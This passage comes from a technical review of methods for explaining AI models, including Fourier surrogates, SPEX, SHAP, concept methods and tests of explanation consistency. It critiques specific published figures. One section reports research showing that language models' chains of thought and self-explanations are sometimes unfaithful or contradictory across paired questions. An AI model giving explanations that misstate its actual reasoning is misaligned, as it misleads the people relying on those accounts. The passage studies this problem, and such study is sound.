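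### What extra surrogates gain

On ImageNet at r = 1, the error of Harmonica with pairs falls from 0.129 with one surrogate to 0.057 with three and 0.043 with nine. Over all masks, the error falls much less, from 0.169 with one surrogate to 0.149 with three and 0.146 with five. More surrogates don't always help. On SST-2 with up to 16 words removed, the error rises from 0.0715 with five surrogates to 0.0726 with nine, perhaps because each surrogate then has fewer masks to learn from.

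The penalty that pulls the surrogates towards their average reduces accuracy only slightly. With five surrogates on SST-2 at r = 1, the error is 0.022 without the penalty and 0.023 with λ₂ = 1, compared with 0.054 for a single surrogate. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much closer together the penalty brought the five surrogates, so these results aren't enough to judge the trade-off.

### Two results that need correction

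The paper's abstract reports errors "up to 31.8 times lower" than those of other techniques. The body of the paper attributes this figure to a comparison between Harmonica-anchor, with nine surrogates, and integrated gradients on ImageNet at r = 1. But the error of integrated gradients there is 0.2322 and that of Harmonica-anchor is 0.0430, a ratio of 5.4. The figure of 31.8 comes from the comparison with Integrated Hessians, whose error of 1.3681 is more than five times that of the next worst method. Harmonica-anchor's error is 2.8 times lower than that of SHAP, the best competitor in that test, and it uses nine surrogates while SHAP uses one.

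The second problem concerns the truthful gap, the part of the squared error that comes from choosing the wrong coefficients. It is a sum of squares, one for each permitted term. The paper's Appendix K instead estimates

$$\Bigl(\sum_{S\in\mathcal{C}}(\hat f_S-\hat g_S)\Bigr)^2,$$

which is the square of a sum. The two differ because positive and negative errors can cancel before the squaring, and errors with the same sign reinforce one another. In the insulin example, the true gaps for linear functions are 0.19 for SHAP's surrogate A + B + 2C and 2.44 for 3 + C. The formula in the appendix gives 0.56 for both.

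The mistake seems to have affected the published numbers. For IMDb with terms up to triples, the paper reports truthful gaps of 0.540 for Harmonica with pairs, 1.390 for SHAP, 5.343 for LIME and 15.528 for Faith-Shap. A truthful gap is part of the squared error, so it cannot be larger than that error, and Faith-Shap's error of 0.0744 over all masks has a square of less than 0.006. Unless the paper applied a scale factor without mentioning it, these are not truthful gaps. Even if they were, they wouldn't fully support the claim that Harmonica beats every competitor, because on ImageNet Faith-Shap (0.430) and Shapley-Taylor (0.474) both score better than Harmonica with pairs (0.660).

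### Inputs of a thousand words

Harmonica must list every permitted term before it starts. A text of 1,000 words has about half a million pairs and 166 million triples, so listing all the triples is infeasible. SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, searches for the important terms without listing the candidates.

SPEX uses carefully designed masks instead of purely random ones. The model's outputs on one batch of masks yield 256 numbers, each the sum of many Fourier coefficients. SPEX then changes the masks systematically and repeats the measurement. Each coefficient keeps or flips its sign, depending on which features it involves. If one large coefficient dominates a sum, its pattern of signs identifies its features. The patterns follow an error-correcting code from digital communications, so SPEX can usually read them even when smaller coefficients add noise. It then subtracts each term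 it has found and searches again.

The result is one surrogate for all masks, as with Harmonica. Kang and colleagues call its accuracy faithfulness and measure it on 10,000 random masks per input:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{mean squared error of the surrogate}}{\text{variance of the model's output}}.$$

A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always predicts the average output scores 0. On the insulin table, 1.25A + 1.25B + 2.25C scores 0.92, SHAP's surrogate scores 0.83, and 3 + C scores −0.17, which is worse than always predicting the average.

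They tested 160 film reviews on DistilBERT, a small language model trained to judge sentiment. Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf were too slow for the longer reviews.

| Words in the review | SPEX | LIME | SHAP | Faith-Shap, up to pairs | Faith-Banzhaf, up to pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 | – | – |
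| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | – | – |

The perfect score in the first row means little, because SPEX makes at least 16,128 calls to the model at the setting used for these figures, and a 13-word review has only 8,192 possible masks. The longer reviews are a real test, since SPEX needs about 43,000 calls for a text of 1,000 words or more, a tiny fraction of the possible masks.

SHAP scores so low because it is designed to match the model's output on the original text, as Kang and colleagues point out, while the test uses texts with about half the words missing. Sampling error may also lower its scores, since SHAP must estimate over a thousand weights from a limited number of masks. The test again suits methods that treat all masks equally.

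The results give some support to Harmonica's sparsity assumption. For the longest reviews, SPEX needed 82 terms on average, fewer than one for every ten words. But those terms left 29% of the variance unexplained, and it is unclear from the scores whether the rest comes from many tiny terms or from large ones that SPEX missed.

A single surrogate does worse when a language model answers questions about a text. The surrogate has to predict the model's tendency to repeat its original answer when parts of the text are missing. On HotpotQA, where the answer depends on several Wikipedia articles, SPEX scored 0.63 and LIME 0.53 for inputs of 64 to 127 sentences. On DROP, which requires counting or arithmetic, SPEX scored 0.48 and LIME 0.43 for passages of 256 to 511 words. Both methods therefore leave about half of the model's behaviour on DROP unexplained.

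### Fewer calls to the model

Tens of thousands of calls per explanation take a lot of compute with a large language model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of calls roughly tenfold by using the fact that important large groups of words usually contain important smaller groups. It runs the model on randomly masked inputs, trains a set of decision trees to predict the outputs, and extracts the Fourier terms from the trees. About 200 terms are enough to preserve the trees' accuracy.

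The tests of ProxySPEX used inputs of 60 to 512 features, with between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masks for n features. For 100 features, this means about 1,300 to 5,300 model calls, while SPEX needs about 20,000. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear lasso on the same kind of masks. That lasso is almost the same as Harmonica restricted to single features, so this comparison isolates the value of interactions, unlike the earlier ImageNet table. As the number of masks grew, linear surrogates stopped improving, while ProxySPEX kept getting better.

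The evidence for the hierarchy comes from 20 inputs. For each of the largest Fourier terms, Butler and colleagues measured what share of the groups with one feature fewer were also among the largest. The average was above 80%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a single feature automatically scores 100% once the constant term is on the list. The five largest insulin terms are the constant, the three single signals and the triple. They average 80% even though none of the three pairs inside the triple made the list. The paper's simulations confirm that the trees do badly when a model has a few important large groups without important smaller ones.

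Both papers also acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than a plain list of weights. A surrogate with 200 terms may be consistent and fairly accurate, but a doctor would struggle to use it.

### Reading SHAP from a Fourier expansion

A Fourier expansion can also produce ordinary SHAP weights. The Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i=2\sum_{S\ni i,\;|S|\text{ odd}}\frac{\hat f_S}{|S|}.$$

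For signal A in the full insulin record, this gives 2 × (0.625 − 0.375/3) = 1. Pairs drop out because they contain an even number of features. Changing all three pair coefficients would therefore alter most of the doses in the table but leave SHAP's weights for this patient the same. This is one reason the weights predict other scenarios so poorly.

Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2025), in *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation*, use a closed formula of this kind to make SHAP faster. They first build a compact Fourier expansion of the model, which is exact for decision trees and approximate for other models, and then calculate the SHAP values from it by simple addition. The expansion has to be built only once, so further explanations take little computation. *SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) bounds how far the SHAP values shift when small terms are left out,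 based on the root-mean-square size of the omitted part. For the insulin patient, leaving out the triple term, of size 0.375, raises each weight by 0.25.

Faster SHAP values still change from one scenario to the next, but the expansion can explain the change. When signal C is missing, subtracting the pair coefficient for A and C from A's own coefficient gives 0.625 + 0.125 = 0.75, and A's weight becomes 1.5. The same eight coefficients therefore produce both of the doctor's explanations, one with a weight of 1 for A and the other with a weight of 1.5.

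## Why universal consistency is harder

Zhang and colleagues assert that universal consistency is harder to achieve than global consistency, but they give no argument for this. They only conjecture that achieving it will require foundation models, which are large models, such as language models, trained on very broad data. There are several possible reasons for the difficulty, some stronger than others.

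The claim that universal consistency is harder can only apply to readable surrogates that also have a small error. Consistency alone is no harder in the universal setting, because a method that always returns the same constant is still perfectly consistent.

### More scenarios, but also more concepts

Universal consistency implies global consistency if the scenarios include the masks of the original input, because a universally consistent method returns one function for all scenarios. For example, an invented model gives a sentence 50 points, plus 30 for "happy" and another 15 for "happy" with "very". None of the eight masks of "I am happy" contains "very", so on those masks the explanation that lists all three numbers simplifies to "50, plus 30 for 'happy'", which refers only to the sentence's own words.

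Global consistency doesn't guarantee universal consistency. For example, a method could return the short explanation for every sentence without "very" and the long one for every sentence with it. It would be consistent across the masks of "I am happy", but not once someone adds "very".

Concepts such as sarcasm complicate the implication because they can vary from mask to mask. A single function still covers every mask, but restating it in terms of the words in the input may take a very long formula. A globally consistent explanation may therefore not exist if it must also be short.

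So far this makes the universal setting look at least as hard as the global one. But the universal setting also allows more concepts. Let 𝒢_V be the readable functions that use only the vocabulary V, and let Σ be the set of scenarios. The smallest worst error that a readable surrogate can have is

$$E(V,\Sigma)=\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}_V}\;\max_{s\in\Sigma}\,|f(s)-g(s)|.$$

The universal setting adds scenarios, which can never lower this number because the old scenarios still count, and concepts, which can never raise it because the old surrogates remain available. The universal setting is therefore harder only when the extra scenarios raise the number by more than the extra concepts lower it.

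The next table gives E for the invented model. The wider set of scenarios contains the 16 masks of "I am very happy".

| What the surrogate may use | Masks of "I am happy" | Masks of "I am very happy" |
|---|---|---|
| "happy" | 0 | 7.5 |
| "happy" and "very", each with its own weight | 0 | 3.75 |
| "happy", "very" and the two together | 0 | 0 |

A surrogate without the concept "very" must predict the same score for "I am happy" (80) and "I am very happy" (95), and the best compromise is 87.5. Adding "very" fully offsets the difficulty of covering the extra scenarios, but only if the reader also accepts a term for the combination of "very" and "happy".

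### Counting the scenarios

The 16 masks of "I am very happy" are a very small universal setting. If an editor may insert any word anywhere, the number of scenarios grows quickly.

Pi and Zhang (2025), in *Minimum size of insertion/deletion/substitution balls*, give a new proof of a formula by the mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein for the number of different sequences that result from t insertions. For a sentence of n words and a vocabulary of q words, it is

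$$\sum_{i=0}^{t}\binom{n+t}{i}(q-1)^i.$$

With the 25,000-word vocabulary of Zhang and colleagues' text network, the counts for "I am happy" are these:

| Change to the sentence | Number of different results |
|---|---|
| Deleting any of its words, or none | 8 |
| Inserting one word | 99,997 |
| Inserting two words | 6,249,625,006 |
| Inserting three words | about 312 trillion |

Inserting one word gives slightly fewer than 4 × 25,000 sentences, because adding a second "happy" before or after the first produces the same text, and likewise for "I" and "am". Insertion counts are the same for every three-word sentence. If the editor may also replace one of the words, a single insertion gives more than 3.7 billion results, by Pi and Zhang's lower bound.

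These numbers are only weak evidence that universal consistency is harder. A 50-word review has about 1.1 quadrillion masks, far more than the six billion sentences with two insertions, but methods like Harmonica use only a sample of the masks. A computer could run the model on all 99,997 sentences with one insertion.

The larger problem is deciding how much weight to give each scenario. Only four of the 99,997 sentences contain "very", and it comes directly before "happy" in only one of them. A random sample of 2,000 would have about an 8% chance of including any of the four. The short explanation, "50, plus 30 for 'happy'", is wrong by 15 points on those four and right on all the others. Its root-mean-square error over the whole set is therefore less than 0.1 points, even though it fails on the one question a reader is likely to ask.

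Giving more weight to sentences people would actually write solves this, but the score then depends on whose writing supplies the weights. Weighting all masks equally is also artificial, since most masks produce broken sentences. But it at least gives everyone who explains the same input the same default, and it means a modest sample of masks can provide some information about every word in the input.

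### Texts of any length

If the scenarios include texts of any length, there are infinitely many. A surrogate can still be correct for all of them, but nobody can confirm this by running the model on each one.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, by Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), shows how hard it can be to confirm universal consistency any other way. It covers transformer encoders, a type of network that many text classifiers use, and studies the problem of deciding whether any text makes a given network return a given output. In one example, the explanation for a spam filter's rejections is a small set of words such that the filter rejects every message containing all of them. Checking the explanation requires finding out whether the filter accepts any message containing all of those words.

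This problem is undecidable for some classes of transformer encoder, meaning no program can give the right answer for every network in the class. The proof uses idealised networks in which each attention step attends only to the highest-scoring positions. It still holds if the precision of the calculations grows only slowly with the length of the text.

Limiting the length of the text makes the problem decidable for every computable network, since a program can try every text within the limit. The general problem is still NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete, depending on how the length limit is written. In the NEXPTIME-complete case, any method's worst-case running time provably grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. Doing all calculations with a fixed number of bits, as real computers do, also makes the problem decidable, but the worst cases can still take extremely long to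 solve.

This result gives the universal setting a difficulty that the global one lacks, because a program can always finish checking the masks of one input, even if a long text takes far too long. But the result covers whole classes of networks and does not show how hard the check is for any particular spam filter. Sälzer and colleagues note that it does not rule out methods that sometimes fail to give an answer. It also concerns certainty about every text, while a doctor or a moderator may be content with an explanation that held in the thousand cases they tried.

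### No complete list of concepts

In the global setting, the Fourier terms are a complete list of building blocks for any function of the masks.

A complete list also exists for any finite set of texts. It could have one term for each text, equal to 1 for that text and 0 for all others. But for texts of exactly 20 words from a vocabulary of 25,000, this list would have about 10⁸⁸ terms, and none of them would be a concept that helps a reader. We lack a complete list whose terms are concepts people use, such as sarcasm, politeness or the absence of an infection.

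An incomplete list can mislead even when the calculation is correct. Suppose a model gives a film review 80 points and subtracts 40 if it is sarcastic. It ignores exaggeration, but the two often go together:

| Type of review | Number of reviews | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic and exaggerated | 4 | 40 |
| Sarcastic only | 1 | 40 |
| Exaggerated only | 1 | 80 |
| Neither | 4 | 80 |

If the explanation can include only exaggeration, the best fit is 72 points, minus 24 for an exaggerated review. If it can also include sarcasm, the weight for exaggeration changes from −24 to 0, and the weight for sarcasm is −40.

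When all masks are equally likely, the features vary independently of one another, so this cannot happen. In the insulin table, the Fourier coefficient for A is 0.625 whether or not the surrogate also includes the pairs, and a signal that the model does not use would get a coefficient of 0. Zhang and colleagues' definition of truthfulness also works for concepts, if someone supplies the list of concepts and a weight for each text. But by that definition, if the list contains only exaggeration, the surrogate "72, minus 24 for exaggeration" is perfectly truthful even though the model does not use exaggeration.

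Researchers have looked for a natural list of concepts inside models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activations as a combination of a few entries from a long list, and people can often recognise what an entry stands for. Some had suggested that these entries might form a unique and complete list of basic features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They found that larger autoencoders contain features that smaller ones miss, so the smaller lists are incomplete. When they trained a second autoencoder on the entries of the first, they found that entries in a large list often break down into combinations of entries from a smaller one, so the large list isn't made of basic units.

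Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for such units in another way or choosing the list's size to suit the task. Their result counts against one popular method but doesn't prove that a natural list is impossible. The global setting also requires a choice about whether the features are words or whole sentences. But once that choice is made, the list of features is automatically complete, unlike a list of concepts.

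### Which absence to mention

If all three words of "I am happy" are in the 25,000-word vocabulary, the other 24,997 are missing from the sentence. Zhang and colleagues single out "very" in their example, but they give no rule for choosing it over "extremely", "not" or an unrelated word such as "table".

Philosophers have worked on two parts of this problem. One is that an explanation usually answers why one thing happened rather than another. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that "Why did Adam eat the apple?" needs a different answer depending on whether the asker wants to know why it was Adam and not someone else, why he ate an apple and not another fruit, or why he ate it instead of leaving it.

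Peter Lipton proposed that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we should cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the case of the second. He discussed paresis, a disease that only people with syphilis get, and few of them do. Syphilis explains why Jones rather than Smith has paresis, since Smith never had syphilis, but it doesn't explain why Jones rather than Doe has it, since Doe had syphilis too.

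Suppose the invented model also subtracts 60 points when "not" comes before "happy". If a reader asks why "I am happy" scored only 80 when "I am very happy" scored 95, the explanation should be the missing "very". If the reader instead asks why it scored as high as 80 when "I am not happy" scored 20, the explanation should be the missing "not".

If the reader names the other sentence, such as "I am very happy", it is clear which word matters. The problem also becomes global again, because "I am happy" is "I am very happy" with "very" masked. But a reader who asks "Why only 80?" may not have another sentence in mind, and the question doesn't determine whether the explanation should mention "very", "extremely" or "deliriously".

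Philosophers who write about absences as causes deal with a similar excess. If a plant dies because nobody watered it, then every person's failure to water it seems to be a cause of its death. David Lewis accepted that there are countless such causes and thought that we have no reason to mention most of them. Helen Beebee denied that absences are causes but allowed them in explanations. Sarah McGrath argued that an omission is a cause only if the missing event would have been normal. On her view, if Barry promised Alice to water her plant, his failure to do so caused its death, but a stranger's failure did not.

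We can turn this into a rule for text by multiplying the effect of adding a word by the chance of finding it there. The figures in this table are invented.

| Missing word | Effect of adding it before "happy" | Chance of finding it there | Effect times chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −60 | 2% | −1.2 |
| deliriously | +18 | 0.01% | +0.002 |
| very | +15 | 5% | +0.75 |

Among the words that raise the score, "deliriously" has the larger effect, but the rule picks "very". A language model could estimate these chances, which gives some support to the conjecture about foundation models. But the rule covers only part of what McGrath means by "normal". Barry's promise makes his omission count even if he usually forgets his promises, and frequencies don't capture that. The answer also depends on the comparison group. "No infection" is worth mentioning for a patient on a hospital ward, where infections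 are common, but perhaps not for a healthy-looking patient at a routine check-up.

Strictly speaking, choosing what to tell the reader is separate from consistency. A single surrogate with terms for "very", "not" and a thousand other words could stay the same for every sentence and still supply a different remark for each question. The choice affects consistency only because a readable surrogate must be short. If it has room for two absent words, a method that chooses them separately for each sentence will return different surrogates.

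### Concepts need an interpreter

A surrogate made of word weights predicts by simple arithmetic. If a surrogate instead uses a concept such as sarcasm, a person or a program must first judge whether the concept applies to the new text, and that judgement can be wrong.

The explanation "80, minus 40 if the review is sarcastic" perfectly describes the earlier review-scoring model. But a reader who misjudges sarcasm in one review in ten will be off by 40 points on those reviews, which gives a root-mean-square error of about 12.6 points across all reviews. A test would attribute that error to the explanation rather than to the reader. More concepts make this worse. If an explanation uses five concepts and the reader judges each correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five judgements are right for only 59% of texts.

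The interpreter can also make a bad explanation look good, because someone with experience of similar models may predict the right score without using the explanation. A test must therefore compare the predictions people or programs make with and without it.

Verbal explanations also complicate the definition of consistency, because a sentence such as "sarcasm lowers the score" is not a function until a reader interprets it. Readers with different ideas of sarcasm turn it into different functions, so a method could print the same words every time and still be inconsistent. It could also be consistent while printing different words, if every reader applies them in the same way.

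Using a fixed interpreter solves this. If "sarcastic" means whatever a particular classifier labels as sarcastic, the explanation stands for one definite function. But the reader must then understand or trust a second model to understand the first.

This difficulty remains even when the only scenarios are the masks of one review.

### A concept that makes exactness easy

The extra vocabulary also has benefits, and a model based on parity shows how large they can be. Suppose that an input has three features and that the model returns 1 if an even number of them is missing and −1 if an odd number is missing. In the Fourier notation, the model is

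$$f(x)=x_1x_2x_3.$$

Its only non-zero coefficient is the one for all three features together. By Parseval's identity, the best surrogate that uses only single features and pairs is therefore the constant 0, whose root-mean-square error is 1. The mean absolute error and the largest error are also at least 1 for any surrogate g without the triple term, because f(f − g) averages exactly 1 over the masks and f is always 1 or −1.

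SHAP starts from −1 and gives each feature a weight of 2/3. The next table compares its surrogate with the single concept "an even number of features is missing", which predicts 1 if true and −1 if false.

| Features kept | Number of masks | Model | SHAP's surrogate | "An even number is missing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.33 | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | −0.33 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

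The concept is correct on every mask. SHAP's surrogate is always exact for the full input, but its root-mean-square error here is 1.15, higher than if it always predicted 0.

With only three features, adding the triple term would give the same result. With 20 features, a surrogate with all 1,351 terms for up to three features would do no better than the constant 0, but the concept is still one short phrase that anyone who can count can apply.

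If a reader accepts the concept, the model is in 𝒢 and the impossible trinity theorem doesn't apply, as with the formula for the insulin doses. Parity is an extreme case, but ordinary concepts may work similarly. For example, if a model responds to sarcasm, describing its behaviour by which individual words are present or absent could take thousands of terms.

The concepts an explanation can use must be limited in some way. The concept "the model gives this text a high score" would make the explanation of any yes-or-no classifier exact, consistent and very short. But it is useless, because a concept helps only if the reader can judge whether it applies without running the model.

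### The ideal language model

Zhang and colleagues claim in Proposition E.1 of their paper that an infinitely large, error-free and perfectly truthful language model would be interpretable, exact and consistent.

In the proof, the model is its own explanation, so the surrogate g equals the model f. With no remaining error, the model has perfect knowledge of every problem. Perfect alignment ensures that its explanation of itself is truthful, which makes it interpretable, at least for problems that a computer can solve and that have a finite description.

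The step about perfect knowledge doesn't follow from its assumptions. In the training that the proposition describes, a model learns to fill in hidden words. Under the usual measure of error, it scores zero only if it is certain of the right word every time, which is impossible for "I am ___" when people write both "happy" and "tired" there. The proposition could instead mean that the error is as low as the language allows. In that case the model knows what people tend to write, including their mistakes, which is not the same as knowing the answer to every problem.

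The proof's step from truthful to interpretable changes what both words mean. Earlier in the paper, "interpretable" means belonging to 𝒢, and "truthful" describes a member of 𝒢 that captures everything about the model that the permitted terms can express. In the proof, "truthful" describes a model that makes no false statements, and "interpretable" seems to mean that people can rely on what the model tells them about itself. The paper does not connect these meanings. A statement can be true without helping anyone understand, as in "The dose is 4 units because the network's calculations came to 4."

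"Explanation" also has two meanings in the proof. If the explanation is the model itself, as g = f requires, it is exact and consistent, but so is any network used as its own explanation, even a small, badly trained one. This result does not depend on infinite size or perfect training, and the network is no more readable than before.

If the explanation is instead text that the model writes about itself, people may well be able to read it. But the text is not the function f, so the first step of the proof no longer applies. The model might write a different text for each input, and each might describe only part of what the model does. A true explanation of why "I am happy" scored 80 doesn't have to cover "I am very happy".

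One could defend the proposition by redefining "interpretable" to mean that people can ask a model anything about its behaviour and get a true answer they understand. That is a sensible goal, and it would suit the universal setting, because people could ask about any word or concept. However, it drops the requirement of a single simple surrogate, which is what made the three properties conflict. It also assumes that every question has a true answer short enough for a person to follow, which is uncertain for a very complicated model.

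The appendix cites DINO, an image model whose attention maps highlight parts of a picture, as another sign that large models are beginning to explain themselves. But these maps refer only to parts of the picture being explained, so they belong to the global setting, not the universal one.

Even if the proposition were true, it would cover only a language model explaining itself. The doctor wants an explanation of the insulin system, which is a different model. A language model could help by listing likely absences, judging whether a concept applies, or proposing a concept like parity that makes a short explanation possible. But its explanation of the insulin system would be a surrogate like any other. If the system isn't simple enough to belong to 𝒢, a single readable surrogate covering all patients must be wrong about at least one of them.

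## Tests of explanations that go beyond the input's features

A full test of universal consistency would vary everything an explanation mentions, including things the input lacks. It would check whether the explanation stays the same and measure how well it predicts the model's outputs. None of the tests below was designed for Zhang and colleagues' definition, and each covers only part of such a test.

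### Pertinent negatives

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that finds the smallest addition to an input that would change a classifier's prediction. The medical equivalent is a pertinent negative, a symptom whose absence helps justify a diagnosis. For example, cough, cold and fever fit both flu and pneumonia, so a doctor who diagnoses flu may add that the patient has no chills or sputum. This method is the closest existing match for explaining "I am happy" by the missing "very".

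For an input x, the method searches for an addition δ that minimises

$$c\,\max\Bigl\{F_t(x+\delta)-\max_{i\neq t}F_i(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\Bigr\}+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\gamma\lVert x+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2 .$$

F_i is the score for class i, and t is the class that the model predicts for x. The first term falls as another class's score rises relative to that of t, and stops falling once that class leads by κ. The next two terms keep the addition small and limit it to a few features. AE is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs images poorly if they are unlike its training data, so the last term favours realistic results. The weights c, β and γ set the relative importance of these goals.

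The search may only add to the input, so for a white digit on a black background it may brighten black pixels but not darken white ones. For one handwritten 3, it found a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned the digit into a 5. The explanation is that the model classifies the digit as a 3 partly because this line is missing.

The match with the "very" example is imperfect. If the invented scoring model from earlier calls anything above 50 positive, the pertinent negative is "not", which lowers the score of "I am happy" from 80 to 20. Adding "very" only makes the sentence more positive, so it could be a pertinent negative only if the model had a separate class for very positive sentences. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual explanation, meaning a small change that would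 have altered the outcome.

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested the method on digits, company invoices and brain scans. Adding the pertinent negative changed the predicted class every time. This shows little more than that the search always succeeded, because the method accepts only additions that remove the predicted class's lead.

A network rated each invoice as low, medium or high risk, and experts reviewed the explanations for 45 of them. They accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. This figure has no baseline, because LIME and the other method in the comparison don't produce pertinent negatives. One medium-risk invoice came from a registered vendor but was for a risky type of goods. Its pertinent negative was that the vendor was not on any list of forbidden parties, and an expert agreed that such a listing would have blocked the invoice. Expert agreement is only indirect evidence about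 the network, which could have reached the same rating for reasons no expert would accept.

The brain-scan test has the same weakness to a greater degree. Dhurandhar and colleagues point out that the explanations fit earlier findings about autism, but the classifier being explained was right only 61% of the time when distinguishing two groups of almost equal size.

These tests go beyond masks by adding something to the input. But they add each pertinent negative only to the input that produced it, so they can't show whether the same line would turn other 3s into 5s. The method returns a new explanation for each input and makes no prediction about any other addition. It can also add only what the representation allows for. The invoice records have an entry for forbidden parties, just as a dictionary representation has an entry for "very", so by its wording the explanation could still count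 as global.

### Concepts inside a network

A user can also ask about a concept that is not on the feature list. Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors for this in 2018:

1. The user collects some images that show the concept, such as stripes, and some random images.
2. A program records the activations of one hidden layer for both sets and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart.
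3. The direction that leads most directly from the random side to the striped side is the concept activation vector.
4. For each image of a class, such as zebras, the program calculates whether a tiny step in that direction raises the score for that class.

The result is the share of images for which the step raises the class score. If the step raises the zebra score for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the result is 0.8.

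This nearly measures one kind of consistency, whether a concept moves the output in the same direction for many inputs. But it ignores the size of the change, and a step inside a hidden layer may not correspond to any possible photograph. So the result, like ConceptSHAP's scores, doesn't predict how adding stripes to a particular photograph would change the output.

Angus Nicolson and colleagues reported in 2024 that vectors for one concept can be inconsistent between layers, mix in other concepts, and depend on where the concept appears in the image.

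Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, first estimate a list of concepts that people have named, then calculate the output from those estimates alone. If the second step is a short formula, the model seems to be universally consistent by construction, since the same formula gives the exact output for every input.

However, the formula is exact only for the network's own estimates. Suppose that a model scores reviews as 80 minus 40 times its estimate of sarcasm. A reader who sees a plainly sincere review takes sarcasm to be 0 and predicts 80. If the network's estimate is 0.7, because the review contains many negative words, the score is 52. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that such mismatches can be systematic, because the estimates can contain information about the answer that is unrelated to the named concept. The formula is then still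 the same for every input, but the network's estimate of "sarcasm" does not measure what the reader means by the word.

### Explanations that contradict each other

A language model's written explanation can refer to anything, so it suits the universal setting best. One can test it by comparing it with the same model's explanations for other inputs. In 2020, Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues searched automatically for inputs on which a model's explanations would contradict each other. They found pairs such as an explanation that an image contains a dog and another that the same image contains no dog.

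*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) applies a similar idea to chains of thought, using questions with no planted hints or other tricks. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, giving a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better than others, but not perfectly.

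These tests check whether explanations agree from one scenario to the next, a part of universal consistency that most other tests leave out. In 2024, Yanda Chen and colleagues fine-tuned language models on artificial examples with consistent explanations. They wanted to prevent cases in which a model explains that sparrows can fly because all birds can, and then answers that penguins can't. But vague or wrong explanations can easily agree too. In this example, a model would also pass if it answered that penguins can fly.

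*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank's remark that tests of faithfulness measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works inside. This is not a drawback for Zhang and colleagues' definition, because that definition concerns only the surrogate and the model's outputs.

### Predicting a model's answers from its explanation

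The other way to test a written explanation is to find out whether it helps someone predict the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the output for the input that the explanation is about. In counterfactual simulation, the reader predicts the output for a changed input. An explanation has counterfactual simulatability to the extent that it makes these predictions accurate. The test usually runs like this:

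1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The experimenter prepares several changed versions of the question.
3. A reader, who may be a person or another language model, sees the original question and answer and predicts the answer to each changed version.
4. A reader makes the same predictions with the explanation.
5. The experimenter runs the model on the changed versions and counts the correct predictions.

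In an invented example, a model answers yes when asked whether a 65-year-old man with chest pain and normal cholesterol has heart disease. It explains, "Yes, because he is over 60 and has chest pain." The model answers yes for anyone with chest pain who is over 60 or has high cholesterol.

| Changed patient | Model's answer | Prediction without explanation | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
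| Aged 45 | No | Yes (wrong) | No |
| High cholesterol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No chest pain | No | No | No |
| A woman | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes |
| Aged 45, high cholesterol | Yes | Yes | No (wrong) |

The explanation raises the reader's accuracy from 3/5 to 4/5. It corrects two predictions but turns a correct one wrong, because it omits the effect of high cholesterol. The patient doesn't have high cholesterol, so this is the kind of missing information that universal consistency concerns.

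The reader's predictions act as a surrogate for the model. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the share of predictions the reader gets wrong when given the explanation, 0.2, is the interpretation error for p = 1 over these five patients. The test does not check whether the model would give the same explanation for each patient.

Yanda Chen and colleagues introduced a test of this kind for language models in 2023. They found that explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often led readers to wrong predictions, and that plausible explanations were not reliably better. They measured readers' accuracy only with the explanation, so their test had no baseline.

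The choice of changed questions matters too. In one of their examples, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. The changed question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the reader must know the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which we could hardly expect the explanation to cover. A universal test would include many such questions because it puts no limit on the scenarios.

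### Favourable results on patient records and similar data

The best results so far are in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026). They tested 18 language models on yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, on topics including heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Six are tables, which they turned into short descriptions. To avoid unrealistic cases, they took the changed inputs from the same dataset and allowed at most two features to differ. Five smaller language models acted as readers.

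Their score is the normalized simulatability gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

In the heart disease example, this is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. The real results for six of the models, averaged over the five readers, were these:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
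|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
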